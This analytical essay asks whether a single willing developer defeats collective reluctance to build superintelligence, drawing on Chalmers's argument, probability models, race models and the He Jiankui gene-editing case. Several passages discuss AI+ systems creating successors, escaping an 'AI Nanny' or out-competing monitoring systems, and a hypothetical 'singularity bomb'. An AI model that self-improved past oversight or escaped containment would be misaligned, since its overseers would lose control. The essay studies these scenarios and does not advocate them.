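# Why one willing developer is enough to defeat collective disinclination toward superintelligence

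## Chalmers's argument for superintelligence and the defeater of disinclination

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far beyond the ability of any human being. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that it will exist within centuries unless something stops the beings who could build it. They might not want to build it. A common reply is that such reluctance prevents superintelligence only if every firm, state and well-funded group able to build it is reluctant, so one exception is enough to defeat it. Judging that reply requires knowing Chalmers's argument and what he allowed to count against it.

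The core idea of Chalmers's argument dates back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good's machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Many people now call it the singularity, a term the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983. For a long time the idea circulated mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities. Chalmers wanted to restate it as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which premise they rejected.

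### The premises and their time frames

Chalmers defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a sceptic about machine consciousness can accept these definitions without conceding that machines can be conscious.

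Other writers use similar terms for different thresholds. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses "super-intelligence" for AI+ and "hyper-intelligent" for AI++. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is close to what Chalmers means by AI. To count as ASI (artificial superintelligence) in their sense, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. That threshold is well above AI+, but it is unclear how it compares with the distance from a mouse to a human.

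With these terms, the argument runs:

1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Absent defeaters, once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three intervals, which Chalmers rounds to centuries. He deliberately chose long intervals. Good had predicted his machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

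Those intervals now look long. Genewein and colleagues think AGI may come within the next decade or less. In *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?* (2026), a podcast interview with Chris Hayes, Chalmers said that the field had moved much faster than he expected, and that people now seriously ask whether AI could match human intelligence within five years. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), several heads of AI companies say the singularity has begun or is close, although AI cannot yet build ever more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

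Reluctance can prevent superintelligence within the period Chalmers had in mind only if it lasts the whole period. If it wore off after twenty years, it would only have caused a delay. The shorter horizon adds a further requirement: if the capacity arrives within a decade, the reluctance has to be in place almost at once.

Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to support the premise that there will be AI. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He also argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He supports the step from AI to AI+ by appealing to what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible,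 since copying a brain more exactly does not make it cleverer. Machine learning probably is, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is a more exact form of Good's idea. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that every system AIₙ in the series creates a successor AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ. By induction, intelligence keeps rising along the series until it reaches AI++. To meet the objection that many small increases need not add up to so large a gap, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a series that started at the human level would pass that mark at the forty-ninth generation. The most doubtful assumption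 is what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He grants that it might fail, for instance because returns diminish.

The qualification "absent defeaters" applies to every link in that series and to the two earlier premises. If the supporting arguments succeed, they show that people, and later machines, will be *able* to take each step, but not that anyone will take it.

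### What a defeater is

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. If the definition covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive unless there are defeaters would be almost trivial. A limit on how intelligent any system can be, for example, is not a defeater, because it would mean that the capacity never existed. Chalmers calls such limits structural obstacles and argues against them separately.

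The principle that connects ability with action appears in a footnote. Someone who has the capacity to do a thing, has enough motivation to do it and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Write C for the capacity, M for sufficient motivation, F for favourable circumstances and A for the act:

C ∧ M ∧ F → A

If a being has the capacity but does not act, then C is true and A is false, so M or F must be false. Either the being lacks sufficient motivation, which Chalmers calls a motivational defeater, or its circumstances are unfavourable, which is a situational defeater, or both. These two kinds of defeater therefore cover every case.

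The principle is nearly true by definition, and in the main text Chalmers says the same of the claim that systems will use their capacities absent defeaters. If a critic pointed to a capable, well-placed being that still did nothing, the natural answer would be that it was not sufficiently motivated. This makes the principle hard to refute, but it doesn't specify how much motivation is enough or who has that much, and whether disinclination is a defeater depends on both.

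Situational defeaters include shortages of resources and disasters, such as a global war or a nanotechnology accident that ends technological progress. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of energy or some other input, but he expects the foreseeable supply of energy to last for many generations of AI+. He also concedes that the line between bad circumstances and missing capacity is blurry. A group of gifted researchers without money, for example, could be described as having the capacity to build AI+ but poor circumstances, or as lacking the capacity. He says that his argument doesn't depend on which description is right. The choice matters more for the reply about a single willing developer, because it determines how many developers count as capable. Chalmers's view of the main bottleneck seems to have shifted. In 2010 he thought it was software, since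 nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In the interview with Hayes, he attributed the revival of neural networks around 2012 largely to computing power, since their designs were much like those that researchers had used for years.

Chalmers lists disinclination and active prevention as motivational defeaters. Disinclination means that those who could build the next system are not motivated enough to do it. Active prevention means that some actors use legal, financial or military means to stop others from building it. Chalmers doubts that they could do this indefinitely.

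Active prevention fits a little awkwardly under that heading. Suppose a laboratory wants to build AI+ and a government cuts off its funds. By the footnote's test, the laboratory has enough motivation but is in bad circumstances, so for the laboratory the obstacle is situational. The motive that matters is the government's. The grouping makes better sense if the being in question is humanity as a whole, which has the capacity to build AI+ but also has a contrary motive that holds it back. If we consider each builder separately, disinclination stops only a builder who doesn't want to proceed, while prevention has to stop one who does.

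### Whose reluctance counts at each step

Defeaters of either sort can arise on the way to AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++. The step determines whose disinclination matters. Until AI+ exists, the builders are people, perhaps working alongside human-level systems once there is AI. After that, the builders are likely to be the AI+ systems, so they would have to be the reluctant ones. Chalmers suggests that this might happen because people design AI+ systems that do not want successors, or because the systems are intelligent enough to see that successors are against their interests. He accepts only in part the idea that a single AI+ with a strong desire for greater successors would be enough to overcome the disinclination of the others.

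Human reluctance is therefore most likely to stop development before AI+ exists. After that, progress is also likely to speed up, since Chalmers expects AI+ systems to run on hardware much faster than a brain. For now, humans still decide whether to proceed. Axios reports that people choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure that trains the most advanced models, though those models are beginning to automate parts of the research.

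### How likely Chalmers thought disinclination was

Chalmers was inclined to regard defeaters as the most serious potential obstacle to an intelligence explosion, and he thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. But he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters, and he put no number on either judgement. He also did not think that considerations internal to AI could rule defeaters out, so an estimate of their likelihood would have to rest on other grounds, presumably facts about people and institutions.

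Hutter, a computer scientist who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, largely agreed with Chalmers and called disinclination "the most (but not very) likely defeater". He attributes this opinion to Chalmers too, but Chalmers was speaking of motivational defeaters in general, including active prevention. Hutter thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for politics to resist technology and market forces, and he pointed to the slow progress of discussions on climate change. These remarks bear more on how hard it is to restrain people who want to continue than on whether they will keep wanting to.

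In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the original paper. He left the argument as it was and restated the defeaters more briefly. The situational ones are catastrophes and resource limitations; the motivational ones are disinterest and a decision not to create successor systems. This version omits active prevention, perhaps only for brevity. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity might destroy itself first, Chalmers replied that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. He could give the same answer to someone who expects disinclination. This answer protects the argument but leaves open how likely superintelligence is, because that depends on how likely the defeaters are.

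Chalmers says very little about human disinclination itself in the 2010 paper. He allows that "most humans" may turn against creating AI or AI+ once the prospect is near. But most humans could not build AI+ even if they wanted to, and his principle about motivation applies to beings who have the capacity. Nearly everyone might oppose the project while a handful of the people able to carry it out favored it. The majority's reluctance would not then be a defeater by itself, because the majority would have to stop the handful, which is active prevention.

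Chalmers's sentence about disinclination is about what most people want, but in other contexts he did consider what a single builder might do. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would watch for and block further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that one rogue project, breaking away before the Nanny was complete, could lead to something worse than having no Nanny. He also thought that, as technology progresses, it is probably inevitable that someone will produce an AI+ outside any confinement.

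## Why one exception is enough, premise by premise

Chalmers's worry about a single rogue project has the same form as the common reply to disinclination, that one builder is enough however many others hold back. The reply combines an indisputable logical point with four assumptions about the world, any of which could be false.

### All, and not all

Suppose that nobody stops anybody, so that reluctance is the only thing keeping capable developers from superintelligence. A capable developer is a firm, state or group with the computing power, people and money to build it within the period in question. Let R(d, t) mean that developer d refrains at time t. Unanimous restraint is then the condition

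∀d ∀t R(d, t)

or, in words, every capable developer refrains at every moment of the period. Its negation is

∃d ∃t ¬R(d, t)

or, at some moment at least one capable developer does not refrain.

A single developer going ahead is enough to make "they all refrain" false, though it is easy to assume that most of them would have to. A hundred more reluctant developers would not change that, and neither would greater determination among the reluctant ones. One developer's reluctance cannot make up for another's lack of it, the way a rich donor can make up for a poor one.

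If one developer fails to refrain at one moment, it follows only that somebody has begun. Suppose that building superintelligence takes L years of work. A firm that starts in March and gives up in June has broken unanimous restraint but built nothing. The exception that matters is a developer that stays capable, willing and free to act for about L years. Unanimous restraint is therefore sufficient for disinclination to work but not strictly necessary, since disinclination would also work if everyone who started gave up before finishing and nobody could pick up the work where they left it. In practice somebody probably could, because people who leave a project take what they know with them and their papers stay in circulation, which makes L shorter for whoever tries next.

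### Bans, curiosity and competition

Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that if the singularity can happen, it will. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Every advance in automation, he argued, brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that forbidding such things "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

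Vinge was writing about bans, but his reasoning applies to reluctance too. Anyone who holds back, whether under orders or by choice, leaves the advantage to someone who doesn't. The argument is strongest when one country holds back alone, because it is then easy to say who the "someone else" might be. It is weaker in the case he described, where all governments are afraid at once, because he didn't say who would carry on in spite of them.

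He also argued that each advance along the way is tempting, and this may be the most durable part of his argument. A developer with no wish to build superintelligence may still want a slightly better product next year. Enough such products could bring it, or a competitor, within reach of superintelligence. Reluctance to build superintelligence does not prevent those earlier steps, so it has to take effect near the end, at a point the developer can recognise and while it can still stop.

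Chalmers heard similar reasoning when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. The consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, despite its risks, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers added that one might even expect an arms race. On this reasoning, a state that would prefer nobody to build AI+ builds it anyway because it expects its rivals to do so. The same state might hold back if it could be confident that they would too.

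Luke Muehlhauser, in a draft chapter that adopted Chalmers's premises, gave a more psychological reason. He thought long-term disinclination unlikely because humans are so curious and human-level AI could bring its creators so much power. Curiosity explains why somebody would want to try, and the prospect of power explains why an organisation would fund the attempt. But general human curiosity is poor evidence about the few organisations able to act on it. The prospect of power also attracts only a developer that expects to stay in control of what it builds, since one that expects to lose control has no reason to think the power would be its own.

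Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, were more cautious than Vinge. They argued that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. The reply needs their claim about how hard it is to stop a willing developer, Muehlhauser's claim about whether there will be one, and two further claims.

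### The four premises

In full, the reply runs:

1. *Capability.* At least one developer is able to build superintelligence within the period.
2. *Willingness.* At least one of the capable developers is willing, in the sense that its motivation outweighs its reasons to refrain.
3. *Freedom.* Nobody stops that developer before it finishes.
4. *Durability.* The restraint of the other developers does not undo its success.
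5. So superintelligence will exist within the period, even if nearly everyone who could build it is disinclined to.

The same developer must be both willing and able to build superintelligence. If the only capable developer is a reluctant superpower and the only willing one is an amateur, nobody will build it. The premises about capability, willingness and freedom apply Chalmers's principle about capacity, motivation and circumstances to one developer. The durability premise is an addition, because his principle doesn't cover what other people do after the developer acts.

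If no developer can build superintelligence, it won't appear, but disinclination isn't the reason. Careless developers can become capable without anyone changing their mind, because they can use cautious people's research. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a fictional Dr Good, whose team discovers the principles of AI and publishes them, but wisely holds off from building a superintelligence until it has done the safety work. Dr Amoral downloads the plans, puts them in his supercomputer and switches it on. The essay's moral is that open publication lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. But Dr Amoral already has a supercomputer. If the machine costs billions, the most careless person in the world probably can't afford it, and the pace depends on the most careless developer who can.

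If every capable developer is unwilling to build superintelligence, disinclination does prevent it. People who reply that one willing developer is enough can accept this. They only have to think such unanimity is improbable. How improbable it is depends on how many capable developers there are and how closely their choices are linked.

Suppose next that a capable developer is willing to build superintelligence but somebody stops it, perhaps by cutting off its chips or passing a law. Again, there is no superintelligence. The reply still shows that widespread reluctance does not prevent superintelligence by itself. That conclusion requires only a developer that is both capable and willing, and it holds here because others had to intervene to stop the developer. But successful intervention refutes the stronger conclusion that people also draw from the reply, that superintelligence will therefore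 arrive. The majority's reluctance still matters in this case, presumably as the reason somebody intervened.

Durability fails for projects that need other people to join in. One worker cannot hold a general strike, however willing. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, classified strategies for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, and works where defectors can do damage but not global damage. A local strategy needs only one group. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, which Yudkowsky considered impossible. He thought that giving up a dangerous technology tends to require unanimity. He compared humanity's position, where a single defector can cause a global catastrophe, to that of someone who keeps dealing cards from a deck and will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

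The comparison assumes that the ace is in the deck and that the dealing continues. That is, it assumes that a willing developer is, or will be, among the capable ones, and that nobody will stop development before that developer succeeds. Yudkowsky made a good point about durability when he argued that whether one defector can do global damage depends on what is technically possible, which people can no more decide than they can decide the speed of light. If all that matters is whether superintelligence will exist, one instance settles the question, and durability is the easiest of the four premises to grant. It is harder to grant when a developer has built only AI+, because others can still interfere with the remaining steps.

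### Wishing, paying and deciding

"Willing" can describe different states. An enthusiast may wish for superintelligence without doing anything about it. A more committed person would give up money, reputation or liberty to bring it about. An organisation is willing when the people who control its budget, computers and staff have committed them to the project. Large projects need an organisation's decision, and personal feelings are an unreliable guide to that. A chief executive might be ready to sacrifice anything and still fail to persuade the board, the investors or the engineers. An organisation can also go ahead although most of its members privately wish that nobody would, because each of them thinks the decision belongs to someone else. Counting enthusiasts will therefore tend to overestimate the number of willing developers, and assuming that everyone who says they are afraid is unwilling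 may underestimate it.

A developer that firmly decides to build superintelligence will try, but it may not succeed. Developers do not know in advance whether they have the capacity, and some that appear capable will spend a great deal and fail. Such a failure is little evidence that disinclination is a defeater, because the developer was willing but lacked the ability, and it may try again with better methods.

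### One scientist against a consensus

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, is probably the best-known example of a single person breaking a scientific consensus on a powerful technology. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a technique for altering DNA, to disable the gene CCR5 and so protect them from HIV. The change was heritable, meaning the girls could pass it on to their children. EuroStemCell's *In the Spotlight* reports that the field was divided over whether to declare a moratorium on heritable editing but agreed that nobody could yet justify such editing.

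He Jiankui's means were modest. According to the encyclopedia entry *He Jiankui*, he took unpaid leave from his university from February 2018 and began the experiment. Advisory Board (2020) reports that he used 11 embryos in six implant attempts before the twin pregnancy. The experiment only partly succeeded, even on his own terms. Tests suggested that one twin had both copies of the gene disabled and the other only one, so the second could still contract HIV.

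Three days after the announcement, the Chinese authorities suspended all of He Jiankui's research. The organisers of an international summit on genome editing, then meeting in Hong Kong, condemned the work and called for a halt to further clinical trials, according to GEN's *CRISPR Babies Researcher He Jiankui Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*. By the trial at the end of 2019, a third baby had been born, to another mother. The Scientist's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail* reports that the court also fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, and gave two collaborators lesser sentences. His business plans failed, and the project did not become a continuing programme of births. He left prison in 2022 and, according to MDLinx's *Now out of jail, this controversial biophysicist*, returned to gene-editing research.

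The He Jiankui case is good evidence for the willingness premise. A broad and sincere consensus did not include everyone with the means to break it, and he was tempted by fairly ordinary rewards, which the court described as "fame and wealth". The rewards of superintelligence would be far larger, but so would one of the deterrents. A developer who believes that superintelligence might kill everyone would have to accept a risk to their own life, which He Jiankui did not face when he risked his career, his liberty and the health of other people's children.

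The case also supports a limited form of the capability premise. In 2015, another team in China edited human embryos in the laboratory, but its work led to no births. Three years later, a less cautious scientist took the next step anyway, much as Dr Amoral went ahead despite Dr Good's patience. But that step needed only a small team and a few embryos. It is not evidence that a similar group could build superintelligence, if that turns out to require many people, years of work and a great deal of computing power.

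The evidence on freedom is mixed. He Jiankui worked in secret, and nobody stopped him in the roughly nine months between the start of his leave and his announcement because hardly anyone knew. Once the authorities knew, they stopped him in three days. A lone developer can therefore finish something small and quick before others react, but a project that takes years, employs thousands of people and relies on large data centres would be much harder to hide. For a project of that size, the case counts, if anything, against the reply. The reply is stronger if the willing developer is a government or has the protection of one. The government that stopped He Jiankui had no stake in his success. If it had, no domestic court would have been likely to do what the court in Shenzhen did.

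As for durability, the restraint of every other scientist did not undo the births, but it did limit their effects. Three children make very little difference to the human gene pool, and heritable editing would change the species only if many others adopted it. Superintelligence could be different. If Good was right about the intelligence explosion, the first systems would build their own successors, and the project could grow without anyone else joining.

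A single case cannot show how often a consensus of this kind breaks. People discuss He Jiankui because he broke one, whereas experiments that every scientist decided not to do get little attention.

### The first AI+ that wants a successor

Chalmers only partly accepted the version of the reply in which the exception is a single AI+ that greatly values creating greater AI+. He thought such a system may well be enough if it is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may control it and block the path to superintelligence.

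If the unwilling developers merely refrain from building superintelligence, it makes no difference whether the willing one becomes capable of it first or last. The order matters when the others can also intervene. If the first AI+ is inclined to build a successor, no system more intelligent than a human stands in its way, and each month of unopposed work could widen its lead. But if a dozen AI+ systems without that inclination already run the main computer networks and monitor them for such projects, a willing newcomer faces rough equals with a head start in hardware and information. Hutter notes that people usually regard the appearance of the first AI+ as the point of no return, but on Chalmers's account that depends on what the first AI+ is inclined to do.

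Being first may still not be enough. The first AI+ might be only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest human, and people might deny it the hardware, electricity and time it needs. The series also continues only if each system wants a more intelligent successor. Chalmers protects his induction from stray exceptions by restricting it to systems with some property φ, such that a system with φ can always produce a more intelligent system that also has φ. For the argument about a single AI+, φ has to include the wish for a more intelligent successor. If the third system has the ability but not the wish, its line ends there. An AI+ that valued the whole series would have a reason to make sure its successors shared the wish, but one that only wanted a cleverer assistant would not. A footnote of Chalmers's describes an extreme case in which each system passes on the wish. The "singularity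 bomb" is an AI+ whose main goal is to destroy the planet and whose second goal is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same two goals, until one of them succeeds.

A system that came later would not necessarily fail either. Chalmers argued that an AI Nanny, a proposed AI+ that would block further AI+, would be much harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence. By the time a Nanny existed at level n, an ordinary system would probably exist at level n + 1, and the established systems might be unable to contain a more intelligent new one. He allowed that a worldwide effort with far greater resources than any rival might avoid the problem, but he doubted that coordination on that scale was feasible. This argument is in tension with his suggestion that other AI+ systems could keep a later one under control. The two are consistent only if the established systems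 can make up in numbers, hardware or early warning for what they lack in intelligence, and he thought such questions about future systems difficult to answer.

### Reluctance among AI systems

AI+ systems may not be reluctant at all. Chalmers treats talk of their values as a working assumption and grants that it may be a kind of anthropomorphism. The usual expectation is that they would be eager. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the standard reason, which is that an AI can probably achieve more of whatever it wants by becoming smarter, so it will probably improve itself if it can.

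Salib (2024) disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. A system that builds a more capable successor risks creating one that does not share its goals and would protect its own. On this view, an AI deciding whether to build a better AI has much the same problem as a human deciding whether to build one. The AI might try to stop just before its values started to drift, but Salib doubts that it could do so unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a system is doing from its internal parameters.

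This argument also depends on which ability AI systems gain first. On the Lawfare podcast, Salib said the danger is lower if AI systems can grasp the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves. If the order is reversed, they may improve themselves before they see any reason not to.

Even if Salib is right about most systems, his reason would not restrain all of them. It hardly applies to a system that gains speed by running on more processors, because its goals stay the same. A system with a simple goal may find it easier to pass that goal on intact than one with complicated goals, and so risk less by building a successor. Some systems might not care whether their successors share their goals, and those would go ahead even if others held back. The single-exception reply therefore applies to machines as well as developers.

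People could also make a reluctant AI improve itself. In the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier*, one commenter accepts that an AI may become dangerous before it can build a more powerful AI that perfectly shares its values. The commenter isn't reassured, because developers will have AI systems improve themselves once they are smart enough to do so.

Much therefore depends on the developers, and there may be only a few of them. A million copies of one model share a single design, so if its developer trains it to refuse to work on successors, and the training holds, every copy will refuse. Any flaw in the training would also be present in every copy. Unanimity might then be easier to achieve among a vast number of AI systems than among ten governments, but only if every developer wants it. A willing developer would leave the refusal out. It might even use a system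 with no goals of its own, which would be neither eager nor reluctant. Chalmers thinks such systems might be possible, though he doubts that people could rely on that approach in the long run. Yudkowsky made the related point that AI systems designed to stop at a fixed level of ability make no difference to the outcome unless they can defeat systems without such a cap or prevent anyone from building them.

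Reluctance that designers put into their systems therefore depends on the designers' own reluctance, so one willing developer is again enough to defeat it. The reluctance Salib describes could instead arise without the designers intending it. It would then obstruct even a willing developer, at least until that developer retrained the system or switched to a more compliant one.

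## The probability that every capable developer refrains

If one willing developer is enough, disinclination prevents superintelligence only when every capable developer refrains. For each capable developer i, let pᵢ be the probability that it builds, meaning that it commits to superintelligence at some point in the period and keeps working on it unless somebody stops it. The developer refrains with probability 1 − pᵢ. Nobody has measured pᵢ for any real developer, so all the values in these calculations are illustrative. The calculations cover only the chance that somebody builds, not the chance that the attempt succeeds.

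### Independent choices

Suppose first that developers choose independently, so that learning what one of them does tells you nothing about the others. The chance of unanimous restraint is then the product of the separate chances:

P(all refrain) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of n developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of building superintelligence, the probability that all of them refrain is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 for five developers, 0.35 for ten and 0.12 for twenty. Although each developer will very probably refrain, with seven or more it is more likely than not that at least one builds it.

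If ten developers decide independently, each must be about 99 per cent certain to refrain for there to be a 90 per cent chance that they all do. An organisation that is 90 per cent certain to refrain falls well short of this, though most observers would call it reluctant.

The number of developers matters much less when each one's chance of proceeding, p, is tiny. If p is 0.01, the probability that twenty developers all refrain is 0.82, and it takes 69 developers to bring that probability below a half. An argument based on how many firms and states there are must therefore also show that p is not tiny.

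*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of a race to develop powerful AI, where some teams always skip safety precautions. The larger the group of competitors, the greater the chance that it includes at least one such team, which then wins because skipping precautions makes it faster. The product rule does not require the developer that proceeds to be faster than the others, only to finish within the period.

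### One eager developer among cautious ones

Real developers are unlikely to share a single value of p. Take five whose chances of building are 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.6. Then

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 ≈ 0.35

which is the same, to two decimal places, as for ten developers at 0.1. Nearly all of the fall is due to the fifth developer. The four cautious ones would all refrain with probability 0.87 if they were alone. If they disappeared and left only the eager one, the figure would be 0.40, barely higher than for all five.

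The eager developer, with a 0.6 chance of proceeding, lowers the probability that every developer refrains by as much as about 45 cautious developers with a 0.02 chance each (ln 0.4 / ln 0.98 ≈ 45). The physician John Sotos offers a shortcut for such comparisons in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), which is about actors able to end civilisation. He counts an actor with k times the base chance as k actors. This works when p is small because the logarithm of 1 − p is then close to −p, which turns the product into a simple sum. Here the shortcut would give only 30 cautious developers, because 0.6 is far above the limit of about 0.1 that Sotos sets for using it.

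Using the average of the five chances overstates the probability that every developer refrains. The mean is 0.148, and if all five developers had exactly that chance, the probability would be 0.45 rather than 0.35. For a given mean, differences between developers always lower this probability, and a single developer with p = 1 reduces it to zero regardless of the others. A survey that found developers to be fairly reluctant on average would therefore make unanimity look more likely than it is.

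The same goes for persuasion. If campaigners made all four cautious developers certain to refrain, the chance of unanimity would rise from 0.35 to 0.40. Halving the eager developer's chance of building superintelligence, from 0.6 to 0.3, would instead raise the chance of unanimity to 0.61.

### Why an extra developer cannot make unanimity more likely

Independence is a strong assumption, but the claim that additional developers cannot help doesn't need it. Let Uₙ be the event that the first n developers all refrain, and suppose that one more becomes capable. For all n + 1 to refrain, the first n must refrain and the newcomer must refrain too. Uₙ₊₁ can therefore happen only when Uₙ happens, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. The exact relation is

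P(Uₙ₊₁) = P(Uₙ) − P(Uₙ and the newcomer builds)

The last term is a probability, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the newcomer refrains whenever the rest do, except in cases with probability zero. This completes the proof, which holds however the developers' choices depend on each other.

How much a new developer lowers the probability that everyone refrains depends on its chance of building given that all the others refrain. A firm that builds only after another developer has done so might have a 30 per cent chance of building overall, but that chance falls to zero if the others all refrain, so adding the firm leaves the probability unchanged. A developer that sees an opening when its rivals hold back may have a much higher chance of building if they all refrain than it has overall.

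The proof compares n developers with n + 1, holding everything else fixed. It assumes that the newcomer's entry doesn't change how likely the others are to build, which is a claim about people and organisations and could be false. Suppose that five developers each have a 0.1 chance of building superintelligence, so the probability that all of them refrain is 0.59. They then learn that a sixth developer, also with a 0.1 chance, has become capable. If the five don't react, the probability that everyone refrains falls to 0.53. If the news alarms them and each becomes half as likely to build, it rises to 0.70. If they start to race and each one's chance of building goes up to 0.15, it falls to 0.40.

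In the volunteer's dilemma from game theory, adding players can make it less likely that anyone acts. Every player benefits if at least one volunteers, but volunteering carries a loss, so each would rather someone else did it. Let r be that loss divided by the benefit. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player is indifferent between volunteering and waiting, so the probability that nobody else volunteers must equal r. The probability that nobody volunteers at all is therefore r^(n/(n−1)), where n is the number of players. If the loss is half the benefit, this probability is 0.25 for two players, 0.42 for five and 0.48 for twenty.

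People do not seem to behave quite like this. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the prediction that each player becomes less likely to contribute as the group grows, but they typically do not find that the chance that anyone contributes falls. The dilemma also poorly describes most reasons for building superintelligence. It fits a developer that sees the project as an expensive favour to humanity and would gladly leave it to others, but a developer that wants the profit or power for itself has no such reason to wait.

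*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how adding teams to a race to build AI changes how carefully the others work. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and a parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, hostility between teams is at the model's maximum and μ is 1, the chance of a disaster rises from 50 per cent with two teams to 80 per cent with five. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, hostility is half as great and μ is 5, the chance of a disaster falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks under those conditions and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. The model assumes that every team is willing to build AI, so these figures cannot be read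 as values of pᵢ, but they are evidence against assuming that a new entrant generally leaves other developers' behaviour unchanged.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Suppose that somebody knew each pᵢ but had no idea how the developers' choices were connected. The chance of unanimous restraint would still have to lie between two bounds:

max(0, 1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ)) ≤ P(all refrain) ≤ 1 − max pᵢ

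The probability that every developer refrains cannot exceed the probability that the most eager one does, which gives the upper bound. The chance that at least one developer builds cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which gives the lower bound. The probability that all refrain is therefore between 0.26 and 0.40 for the five unequal developers, between 0.5 and 0.9 for five developers who each have a 0.1 chance of building, and between 0 and 0.9 for ten or more such developers.

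These bounds cannot be tightened, because some pattern of behaviour reaches each one. If ten developers draw lots to decide which one of them builds, each has a 0.1 chance of building, and the chance that all refrain is zero. If all ten instead follow the verdict of one trusted laboratory, which has a 0.1 chance of telling them to go ahead, the chance that all refrain is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if a thousand developers followed that verdict.

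The upper bound is the more useful one for judging the reply. Some people hope that a shared culture of caution will restrain developers. If one developer still has a 60 per cent chance of building, the chance that all of them refrain cannot exceed 40 per cent, however cautious the others are. To raise that limit, the culture would have to make the most eager developer less likely to build.

### Reluctance that developers share

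Complete dependence between developers' choices is as implausible as complete independence. Developers read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their choices would probably be somewhat correlated even if they never discussed them.

Software engineers have studied a similar problem, because they sometimes commission several versions of a program in the hope that the versions will not all fail at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) restates Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why this hope is too optimistic. Some inputs are hard for every program. If two programs are both more likely to fail as the difficulty rises, their failures are positively correlated, even if the teams that wrote them worked separately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) measured the effect in 48 programs written by AI coding agents. If the failures had been independent, at least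 two programs would have been expected to fail together in about 115 cases over a million test inputs. This happened in 429 cases, 3.7 times as many, including cases where the programs were written by different agents or in different programming languages.

Programs are not firms, so the factor of 3.7 shouldn't be applied to developers, but the reason for the overlap still applies. For developers, the equivalent of a hard input is a situation in which building superintelligence looks attractive to almost everyone, for example because the safety problems appear to be solved.

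Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, models this kind of dependence in a general form. Each of several agents could carry out a policy alone. Each sees some evidence about the policy and then does nothing with a probability that depends on that evidence. Once the evidence is fixed, the chance that nobody acts is the product of the agents' chances of doing nothing, as in the independent case. But all the evidence comes from the same world, so the overall chance is the average of this product over the possible states of that world, which generally differs from the product of the agents' average chances.

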